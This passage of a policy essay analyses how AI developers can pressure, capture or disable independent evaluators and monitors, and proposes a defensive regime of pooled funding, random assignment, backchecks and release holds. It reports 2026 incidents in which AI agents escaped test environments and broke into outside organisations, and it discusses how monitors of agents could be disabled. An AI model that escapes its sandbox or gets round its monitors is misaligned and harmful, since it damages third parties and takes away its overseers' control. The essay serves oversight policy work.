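The developer also sets the release date, and so decides how long pre-release testing can last. METR wrote in April 2025 that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, and that more effort might have revealed higher performance. Suppose an evaluator has three weeks and its standard tests take two. If the tests produce an odd result that would take another two weeks to investigate, the evaluator has to publish it unexplained or leave it out.

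Developers, foundations and governments can all fund evaluators, and any of them can stop. The US testing centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

Permission to publish matters most when an evaluator has seen confidential material. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of its other reports. The requirement gave OpenAI a veto, though that doesn't mean OpenAI used it to remove anything unwelcome.

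Groups that monitor AI companies depend on insurers as well as developers for their legal safety. After OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a one-person nonprofit that monitors AI companies, in 2025, every insurer it approached for legal insurance turned it down (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. A stolen copy of a frontier model would be very valuable, and source code or training details could help a competitor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a leak by an outside evaluator as unlikely, but the risk grows with the number of evaluators. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking something serious in a year, the chance that at least one of ten does so is nearly 5%. Outside tests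 also take time from the developer's own engineers.

Evaluators also make mistakes. One might leave a model too little room to answer, as GPT-6 Astra did in its experiment for Epoch, and wrongly report that the model can't carry out a dangerous task. The developer knows the model well and may spot the error in a draft. This is a good reason to let developers comment before publication, but they can point out mistakes without having a veto.

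Restricting evaluators' access to a model can also cause errors. Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to overlook a dangerous ability, and governments and customers have more reason to trust their findings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers and evaluators agree on access rights, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection before the work begins. This makes it harder for a developer to cut off access once the findings become worrying. But it is difficult to list every kind of access in advance, and a worrying result might lead an evaluator to ask for access that the agreement doesn't cover.

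### Designing a test without controlling the equipment

Adan and colleagues examined what happens when the people who design a test depend on others to run it. Their framework has four parts:

- Power covers design authority, meaning who decides what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, meaning who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models.
- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, and for how long.
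- Adequacy is about whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place where people will use the AI system.
- Independence is the evaluator's ability to choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

The researchers applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They began with more than 200 candidate sources and kept the projects with enough public documentation. Three of them classified every project separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Eight of the projects were evaluations with an African evaluator:

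| Evaluation | Who designed it | Who controlled the infrastructure | African evaluators' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Others | Others | None |
| Joint test of AI agents | Partly Kenya | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | African teams | Others | Partial |
| Lelapa AI | African team | Partly the team | Partial |
| Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti | African teams | African teams | High |

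Of the other four, two were medical studies with no African author in a design or analysis role, and two were reviews for which nobody ran a model.

African teams controlled both the design of the test and its infrastructure in only two of the eight evaluations. This is more informative than the finding that teams that designed a test without controlling its infrastructure never had more than partial independence, which follows almost entirely from the definitions. The researchers rated a project's independence as "partial" if the team controlled the design and publication but relied on infrastructure that somebody could withdraw. They acknowledge that the link is partly built in.

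Two African language projects were fairly cheap to run. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding and used its institutions' own hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteers to label the data. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed about 20 hours on powerful chips for a study of speech recognition. Neither project was testing a frontier model that only its developer can run. Evaluators have a similar freedom with models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because they can keep a copy that nobody can take back.

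Sunbird's rating is also high partly because of how the researchers treated grants. A foundation paid for Sunbird's computing, and the researchers counted grant money as the evaluator's own because the funder can't withdraw it during the grant period. But the foundation can refuse to renew the grant, which would matter to a team that wants to test each new model as it comes out.

### Three joint tests by government institutes

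The African projects might simply have been short of money. To find out, Adan and colleagues examined the roles members played in three tests that an international network of government AI institutes ran jointly between November 2024 and July 2025. All ten members took part in every test, except the United States, which missed the last one, so there were 29 roles in total.

In all three tests, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual test, its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the July 2025 test of AI agents, they also wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but a lead institute ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running a model in any of the tests either, so poverty can't fully explain who runs the models.

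The division of work may have made the scoring less reliable. In the test of agents, automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice bad scores in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools, and the network had no Indian member. The records are not enough to establish that this caused the errors, because AI models often do worse in languages with less training data.

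The study relies on public documents, so a role that looks small may only be poorly described. The documents also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or were happy to specialise in something else. The contracts between evaluators and technology companies are mostly secret. Two of the joint tests are also among the twelve African projects, so the two parts of the study aren't fully independent evidence.

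The study's cases show evaluators depending on others, which could lead to capture. They don't show developers punishing evaluators for their findings.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's conduct towards some of its critics in 2025 comes closer to an attack, although the company gives another explanation. On 19 August a man came to the door of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI. The company asked who had funded the group, when and with how much, and for all the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Midas Project had published a critical 50-page report on OpenAI, based partly on confidential conversations with former employees.

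OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Field reports that OpenAI asked for all of Encode's documents and communications about the law or its "potential impact on OpenAI".

OpenAI was then defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the restructuring. He said the other groups seemed to oppose it too and could in theory have Musk's backing. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates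 with subpoenas*.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid its critics, and Johnston said he would gladly have answered. It is much harder to see why the company needed a small nonprofit's correspondence about a state law to defend itself against Musk. The court also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's inquiries. In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, as Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. That ruling did not decide whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper.

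The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so even a $25,000 legal bill would have used up more than a third of that. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Johnston learned that he didn't have to produce everything, but he still couldn't get insurance. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

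Most of the recipients campaign on AI policy or fund charities, and none of them tests frontier models the way METR does. The Midas Project comes closest to being a verifier because it monitors the companies' practices. Intimidation fairly describes the effect on it, but OpenAI's intention is still disputed. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show why OpenAI chose such a wide range of recipients.

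### Election money, funded benchmarks and acquisitions

AI investors and executives have also spent money to defeat politicians who support regulation. In November 2025 the political committee Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress. The committee's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. As a New York legislator, Bores had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers.

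This is ordinary politics rather than an attack on a verifier, because Bores doesn't check models. It could still affect evaluators, since a law can give them access that a developer would refuse. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Field that OpenAI uses lawyers, political donations and lobbyists as parts of a single strategy. That is an opponent's interpretation, and the subpoenas and the election spending may have been largely unrelated.

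Developers also fund some of the benchmarks (standard tests) used to evaluate their own models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. The following month, Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

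A company has a legitimate reason to commission a harder test when existing ones are too easy for its models. But outsiders had no way to check the verbal promise, and mathematicians who contributed problems may have wanted to know who was paying. The arrangement created a risk of capture, but it is not evidence that Epoch distorted its results.

Smaller projects have similar ties. Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the help of free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors were affiliated with a model provider.

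Some developers have bought in testing expertise. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, which made software that companies used to evaluate their AI applications. This looks like ordinary business, because although Humanloop's customers lost a supplier, the public wasn't relying on it to judge Anthropic's models. But if a developer bought an evaluator like METR, outsiders would have less reason to trust the evaluator's results, even if its staff kept running the same tests.

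### Changes at the US testing centre

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved its emphasis away from safety, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's leaders have changed almost as often. A new director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as well. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White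 House officials to help manage the centre.

The White House doesn't make AI models, so its influence over the centre is political control and not yet capture. It would become capture if officials softened the centre's findings to help the companies it tests, as critics fear. ABC News describes no altered findings, but it is difficult to tell whether there are any because the centre has stopped publishing. In August, Congress began asking about the halt in publication.

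OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company would not normally do if it wanted to disable a tester. It may also prefer one federal tester to different rules in every state. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, says that OpenAI asked California's governor to exempt companies from SB 53's requirements if they worked with the federal government on evaluations. Kwon described the company's comments on the law as an attempt to harmonise it with other standards. Control of the federal evaluator would matter much more if a federal evaluation could replace state requirements.

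In late 2025, the international network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name too. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the one in July 2025. Neither fact proves that the members have become less careful, since they can test models separately.

### Safe harbour for good-faith testing

Testing a model's safeguards can look just like misuse. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, perhaps in hundreds of different ways. If the developer suspends accounts after 20 forbidden requests, the researcher can't finish a test that needs 500. The researcher may also be breaking the terms of service and risking a lawsuit.

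In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for independent testing of AI models, based on the promises that many companies make to people who report security flaws. In the legal part, developers would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. In the technical part, they would promise not to close those researchers' accounts, and could let an independent body decide who qualifies or hear appeals. The technical part matters because researchers who lose access to a model can't finish testing it, even if they are safe from lawsuits.

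Adoption of legal safe harbours for AI research has been partial. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published safe-harbour terms that companies can adopt voluntarily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still lists legal protection as something an evaluator should negotiate with each developer, which suggests that evaluators cannot assume they will have it.

Developers reasonably worry that criminals could pose as researchers to use the proposed safe harbour. Requiring people to register before testing would help, but it would give the developer or some other gatekeeper another chance to turn critics away. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so if an AI agent under test breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim can still sue.

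### When AI agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. These incidents strengthen the developers' case for strict security, since testing a capable agent can do harm. But they also weaken any suggestion that keeping tests inside the company makes them safe.

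OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Union's AI Office documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and formally requested information on security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

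The attorneys general of Alabama and California have subpoenaed OpenAI itself. Alabama sought information about the July intrusion at Hugging Face (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California's subpoena concerns incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Unlike METR or Apollo, these authorities don't need an invitation, and OpenAI can't end their inquiries by withdrawing access. But they are investigating after the damage has occurred, and they may need outside specialists to interpret what they receive. Few people have worked closely with frontier models, and many of them did so as employees of a developer or with its permission.

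## Designing AI evaluation and monitoring to withstand attack

An evaluator could resist pressure better if the company under test controlled less of what the evaluator needs. Larkfield, a hypothetical frontier developer, releases four major AI models a year. It currently chooses its evaluator, pays the bill, decides how much of each model to show and sets the deadline.

### A regime for one developer

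Suppose a law makes Larkfield and its four main competitors pay into a common fund. A public body decides which evaluators are qualified. For each new model, a separate administrator picks one of them at random and pays it from the fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a similar division of roles, and would let neither companies nor evaluators run the administrator. The random assignment and the payment from a central fund come from the Gujarat experiment, as do the backchecks described below.

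The cost looks manageable. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that an assessment lasting several months with fairly deep access costs $1 million or more. Assessing four models a year at each of five companies would therefore cost at least $20 million. Repeating a fifth of the work would add $4 million, and keeping spare staff on standby perhaps another $4 million, which brings each company's share to $5.6 million. Illinois, California and New York treat a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and each share is a little over 1% of that amount.

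Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a fund that developers would set up, starting through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. They could do this without waiting for a law, but a company that disliked the results might stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, has a similar weakness. Meta first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

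Larkfield would no longer decide alone what the evaluator sees. Before testing, the evaluator files a plan that names the model version, the question and the evidence it needs. Larkfield can object and propose an alternative, and an arbitrator then makes a binding decision. If Larkfield still withholds something, the evaluator reports what it couldn't assess, and "insufficient evidence" counts as a formal result. These rules come from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The paper also describes how Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system, failed to give the state auditor complete and timely data, which weakened later audits.

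The evaluator sends its full report to the public body and, on a fixed date, publishes a short statement with its conclusion and the limits of its tests. Larkfield gets two weeks to point out factual errors and may ask the body to black out trade secrets, but it can't stop the statement from being published. Anyone can then publicly challenge a finding. The evaluator must answer, and a panel that took no part in the original work settles technical disputes. The fund keeps a reserve for these panels, for repeat tests and for emergencies, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block its use.

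For the backcheck, a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model. This is easier in one way than backchecking a factory, because the saved copy doesn't change between the two tests. But a more skilled team can get better performance from the same model, so a difference in scores doesn't prove that the first team was dishonest. The administrator could also secretly include an old model that it knows has a dangerous ability, and see whether the evaluator finds it.

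Larkfield runs the computers used for testing, so it might watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends sealed test environments that prevent this. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Larkfield's monitors watch its AI agents between evaluations. The company may run only as many agents as the monitors can keep up with, and an outside witness holds fingerprints of the logs. The evaluator and the monitors both use AI judges from several companies. People also examine a random sample of the judges' verdicts, including unanimous ones, to catch correlated errors.

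### When the evaluator is out of action

All this achieves little if Larkfield may release a model whenever nobody is able to test it. Suppose an attack has a chance q of putting the evaluator out of action and costs k, counting expected fines and damage to the company's name. G is what Larkfield gains by releasing a model that the evaluator would have held back. If the rules let an untested model go ahead, the attack pays whenever

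qG > k

If G is $200 million, a 5% chance of success is worth $10 million, so a company that cares only about money would spend $2 million on the attack. A fine could deter it, but if Larkfield has a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $32 million to make the attack unprofitable. A company that expects its model to pass has little to gain from an attack, so the temptation is greatest when the model is likely to fail, which is also when the evaluation matters most.

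If Larkfield can't release its model until somebody has tested it, the temptation disappears and Larkfield wants to keep its evaluator safe. But a rival may gain by attacking the evaluator to delay the release. If the rival earns an extra $1 million for each day that Larkfield's model stays off the market, a 5% chance of a 90-day delay is worth $4.5 million. A hostile government might attack the evaluator even if it earned nothing from doing so.

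A time limit on the hold gives the rival less reason to attack but restores Larkfield's incentive to do so. If the hold ends after 14 days and each day costs Larkfield $1 million, a successful attack still gains Larkfield $186 million. The administrator can reduce both risks by drawing a substitute evaluator in advance that can take over within a week. The rival can then cause only a week's delay by disabling one evaluator, and Larkfield has to disable two for its attack to succeed.

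| What happens when the evaluator is disabled | Larkfield's expected gain from an attack | Rival's expected gain from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Release goes ahead | $10 million | None |
| Release waits until the evaluator recovers, after 90 days | None | $4.5 million |
| Release waits 14 days at most | $9.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Release waits 14 days at most, with a substitute ready in a week | $0.5 million | $0.35 million |

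If attacking one evaluator costs $2 million and attacking both costs $4 million, only the last rule makes an attack unprofitable for everyone.

That result depends on the two evaluators failing independently. If they share a cloud provider or an insurer, and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, Larkfield's chance of disabling both rises from 0.25% to about 2.6%. The attempt is then worth $4.9 million and is profitable again. If the rival gained $10 million a day, even a week's delay would make an attack worthwhile.

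Keeping the substitute evaluator and dropping the time limit therefore seems safer for a model that could do serious harm. If both evaluators fail through no fault of Larkfield's, a named official could lift the hold and publish the reasons. Companies would lobby that official, but the public would know who made the decision.

The test period for ordinary evaluations should also begin only once the evaluator confirms that the company's file is complete. If an eight-week period began when Larkfield delivered its first file, the company could send a million pages in the seventh week and leave the evaluator little time to read them. Starting at confirmation means that late delivery postpones the evaluation without shortening it. The evaluator could still delay the start by repeatedly asking for more material, and the arbitrator would have to stop that too.

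A hold on release doesn't cover models that Larkfield uses only internally, and the Hugging Face hack happened long before any release. When a monitor fails, the agents it watches should therefore pause or do only reversible work. Otherwise, anyone who wanted them unwatched would have a reason to disable the monitor. But pausing lets an outsider halt Larkfield's work by attacking the monitor, so the company also needs a reserve monitor, preferably a simple one on separate machines.

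### Testing the design against the five mechanisms

Most evidence for these defences comes from other fields, and the last column marks where applying it to AI evaluation is an extrapolation.

| Attack | Defence | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | Deadlines that start with a complete file, a cap on agents, reserve staff | Idle staff, slower work | Moderate; extrapolated from queueing theory and software maintenance |
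| Discrediting | Published methods and a public correction process | Staff time, more material for hostile readers | Weak; extrapolated from experiments on fact-checks |
| Intimidation | Legal costs paid by the fund, few public names | Higher fees, less personal accountability | Weak; extrapolated from individual cases |
| Capture | Lottery, pooled fees, backchecks | Repeated tests, less familiarity with the company | Strong for pollution audits; extrapolated to AI |
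| Takeover | Limited access, two signatures on each report, varied tools, outside log records | Slower work, more software to maintain | Moderate; extrapolated from software break-ins, though the shared errors come from tests of AI judges |
| Any of the five | Hold on release, substitute evaluator | Delay | Untested; reasoning about incentives |

The defence against capture has the best evidence but may work less well for AI. If only eight organisations can test frontier models, banning a dishonest one leaves seven, so evaluators may doubt that the public body would do it. Smaller penalties are more credible. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests making evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense, and giving them no new assignments after serious or repeated failures.

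A binding hold makes discrediting the evaluator less useful, because the hold works whether or not the public believes the evaluator. Larkfield might then lobby the legislators who can change the rule. New York's RAISE Act originally required audits, but the requirement disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Such lobbying is legal, and no evaluation scheme can prevent it.

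The fund removes most of the financial harm of a lawsuit, but it can't protect a foreign employee's visa. After a takeover, the public body could cancel every result since the break-in and order new tests, much as ICLR rolled back its review scores. Nobody can undo the theft if the intruders also used the evaluator's access to copy the model.

### What evaluators themselves propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) has nearly 50 contributors. Several work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which would gain business from more auditing, though some of the paper's proposals would also restrict them.

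The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, ideally in a public register. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in a company they audit, while other team members would only have to declare theirs. The same terms would apply to every engagement, so a developer couldn't choose the auditor that accepts the most lenient ones. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. If that excluded too many experts, recent employees of a developer could still do narrow technical jobs on a larger team.

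Auditors should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, regulators become concerned when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to stay below 15%. According to the paper, frontier AI may have too few companies for such a limit. A common fund would end the dependence on individual clients, but an evaluator might then get all its income from the fund's administrator. Multi-year contracts and a lottery would make it harder for the administrator to punish an unwelcome finding.

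*Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators' pools, industry levies and large business customers as alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit. It recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how they perform, but it calls for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they want accuracy only if mistakes cost them more than they save, as with the life insurers that liked generous bond ratings.

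The paper also defines four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit can support:

| Level | Typical length | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Anything the company deliberately hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million a year |
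| 4 | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

Companies had already tried the first level when the paper came out, and its contributors expected the second to become possible by mid-2026. They thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth was not yet feasible. The fourth, which is the closest to Larkfield's regime, includes several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, and specialists who attack the verification system to find its weaknesses.

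Oddly, the levels require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor only at level 3. The routine, inexpensive audits in Gujarat were badly compromised, so independent pay seems just as important for a three-week evaluation. It may also be the easiest improvement at that level, because it needs no new technology.

A shorter standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation groups founded in December 2025, recommends it as a basis for contracts with developers. As *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the standard, evaluators' pay must not depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Readers should be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, what access the evaluator lacked and what limits applied to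 publication.

Under AEF-1, anyone who owns shares, or has a close relative who does, should stay out of the evaluation, which is a stricter rule than the later paper's. But much of the standard relies on disclosure. Readers would learn that a company had a veto over a report, as OpenAI did over METR's report on GPT-5, but the company might keep that veto. The standard also covers outsiders testing a developer's system, and Adan and colleagues found that it fitted some of their African and joint government cases imperfectly.

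### Who appoints, pays and protects auditors under current rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the results. These rules prohibit the most direct ways of buying a favorable audit, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year. The law doesn't assign auditors at random or require backchecks of their work. It also doesn't limit how long a firm can keep the same client, which even Gujarat's old rules did.

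Illinois auditors check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan and the law's reporting rules. They also assess its internal controls, but they don't have to test a model. They get access to all materials they reasonably need, though the developer may restrict their note-taking or forbid them to copy documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over evaluators' notes can undermine their independence. It mentions the option of escrow, in which a third party would keep the notes.

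The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It chooses what to redact, for instance to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify the redactions. The state also receives a redacted copy. The developer therefore controls, within limits, what the public sees, and an auditor who thinks the summary is misleading has no stated right to publish a different one.

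The audit isn't a condition for releasing a model. A developer that skips it faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small beside the $200 million at stake for Larkfield. The comparison is a little unfair, because an annual audit of procedures would rarely delay a particular model. Illinois does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a form naming their owners and contacts, but the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

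Illinois's frontier AI safety law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations. They can also use an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law has no comparable protection for outside auditors, who could lose the client or be sued.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require an independent audit, but like Illinois, both states impose transparency and incident-reporting duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days, according to Levi and colleagues. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law, unlike California's, has no whistleblower provisions.

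The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models itself, so the developer doesn't choose the examiner. The act mentions access through ordinary interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules for these evaluations give a much fuller list, covering model weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed this list in its comments on the draft. The Commission would still need enough skilled people to use this access.

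The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for access or pay. They could still be captured as they became familiar with the developer's staff, a risk that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests reducing by rotating the evaluators. But rotation wouldn't protect them from pressure by their own government. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

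*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes other laws and bills that cover parts of the design. In September 2026 California created an official designation for evaluators that can show their expertise and independence, but developers don't have to use a designated evaluator. A federal draft called the Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would help careless evaluators as well as honest ones. Connecticut will let companies use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which makes a pass more valuable and so increases the reward for a lenient evaluator.

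Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the state agency finds the federal requirements, including independent audits, at least substantially equivalent. A weak federal test therefore couldn't easily replace the state's audit.

### Scarce auditors, secrecy, cost and official appointment

Evaluators are the scarcest resource. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI probably employ only a few hundred people full-time, including 21 to 50 at METR and about 15 to 20 at Apollo. If each evaluation takes eight people four months, Larkfield and its four competitors need about 53 full-time evaluators, and the backchecks and reserve bring this to roughly 75. There are enough people to fill these roles, but some own shares in a developer or have just left a job at one. For a specialised test, for example on biological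 weapons, the lottery might draw from only two evaluators, and Larkfield could cultivate both.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* repeats a concern from earlier research that many evaluators also share social circles and views about AI risk with developers' staff. If so, several evaluators could miss the same danger even if none of them depends on a developer for money. Recruiting from universities, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, would enlarge the pool of evaluators and might bring in people with other assumptions.

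A substitute evaluator also increases the risk of leaks, though it could prepare on an older model and get access to the new one only if it has to take over. The fee is also a heavier burden on smaller companies. Larkfield can afford $5.6 million, but the same fee would be 11% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million. Fees that rise with company size would fix this, but larger firms would pay more.

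The most serious objection is that a public body could be captured. A lottery stops officials from choosing an evaluator for a particular model, but they still decide who enters the draw. If they strike the three strictest evaluators from a list of eight, even a fair draw will give a biased result. The turnover at the US testing centre suggests that governments may well want this influence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an oversight body that would have several sources of funding and let more than one government appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This would make it harder for a single government or industry to capture the body, but governments would first have to agree on its powers. In the meantime, a country could at least require officials to publish the list of qualified evaluators and their reasons for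 removing any evaluator from it.

### Where the defences conflict

Anonymity conflicts with accountability for evaluators, as it does for fact-checkers. Illinois requires the audit report to list everyone involved and the lead auditor to sign it. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives some reason to insist on the signature, citing research on financial audits in which signing improved the results. The lead auditor could sign publicly while the public body checks the other names for conflicts of interest and keeps them private. The lead auditor would then receive most of the abuse, so the fund should pay for their security as well as any legal costs.

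Attackers can flood an open correction process with objections. Suppose 2,000 objections arrive after a controversial finding, and the evaluator can answer 100 a month. Answering each one separately would take 20 months. If 1,800 of them repeat the same 15 points, the evaluator can answer each point once in public and finish the rest in about two months. It could start with objections that name a particular test, plus a random sample of the others so that a correct but badly written complaint has a chance of an early answer.

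The finding should stand while the evaluator answers objections. If the public body suspended it until the evaluator had answered them all, Larkfield's supporters could block any finding by writing enough letters. But a wrong finding would hurt Larkfield for longer if it stood during this period, so the company's own objections should go to the independent panel, with a short deadline.

Many evaluators make it easier to find a substitute, but they also give a developer more chances to find a lenient one. Suppose each of five evaluators independently has a 10% chance of passing a particular dangerous model. If Larkfield can approach all five and keep the best result, its chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one evaluator is chosen by lot instead, the chance is 10%, however many evaluators there are.

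Larkfield could get some of those chances back by abandoning an evaluation that is going badly and asking for a new draw. The administrator should therefore publish every draw and have the first evaluator report whatever it had found. Larkfield could also move its business to a country with gentler rules. It would gain less from moving if several governments recognised the same standards, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mainly to prevent capture by any one government.
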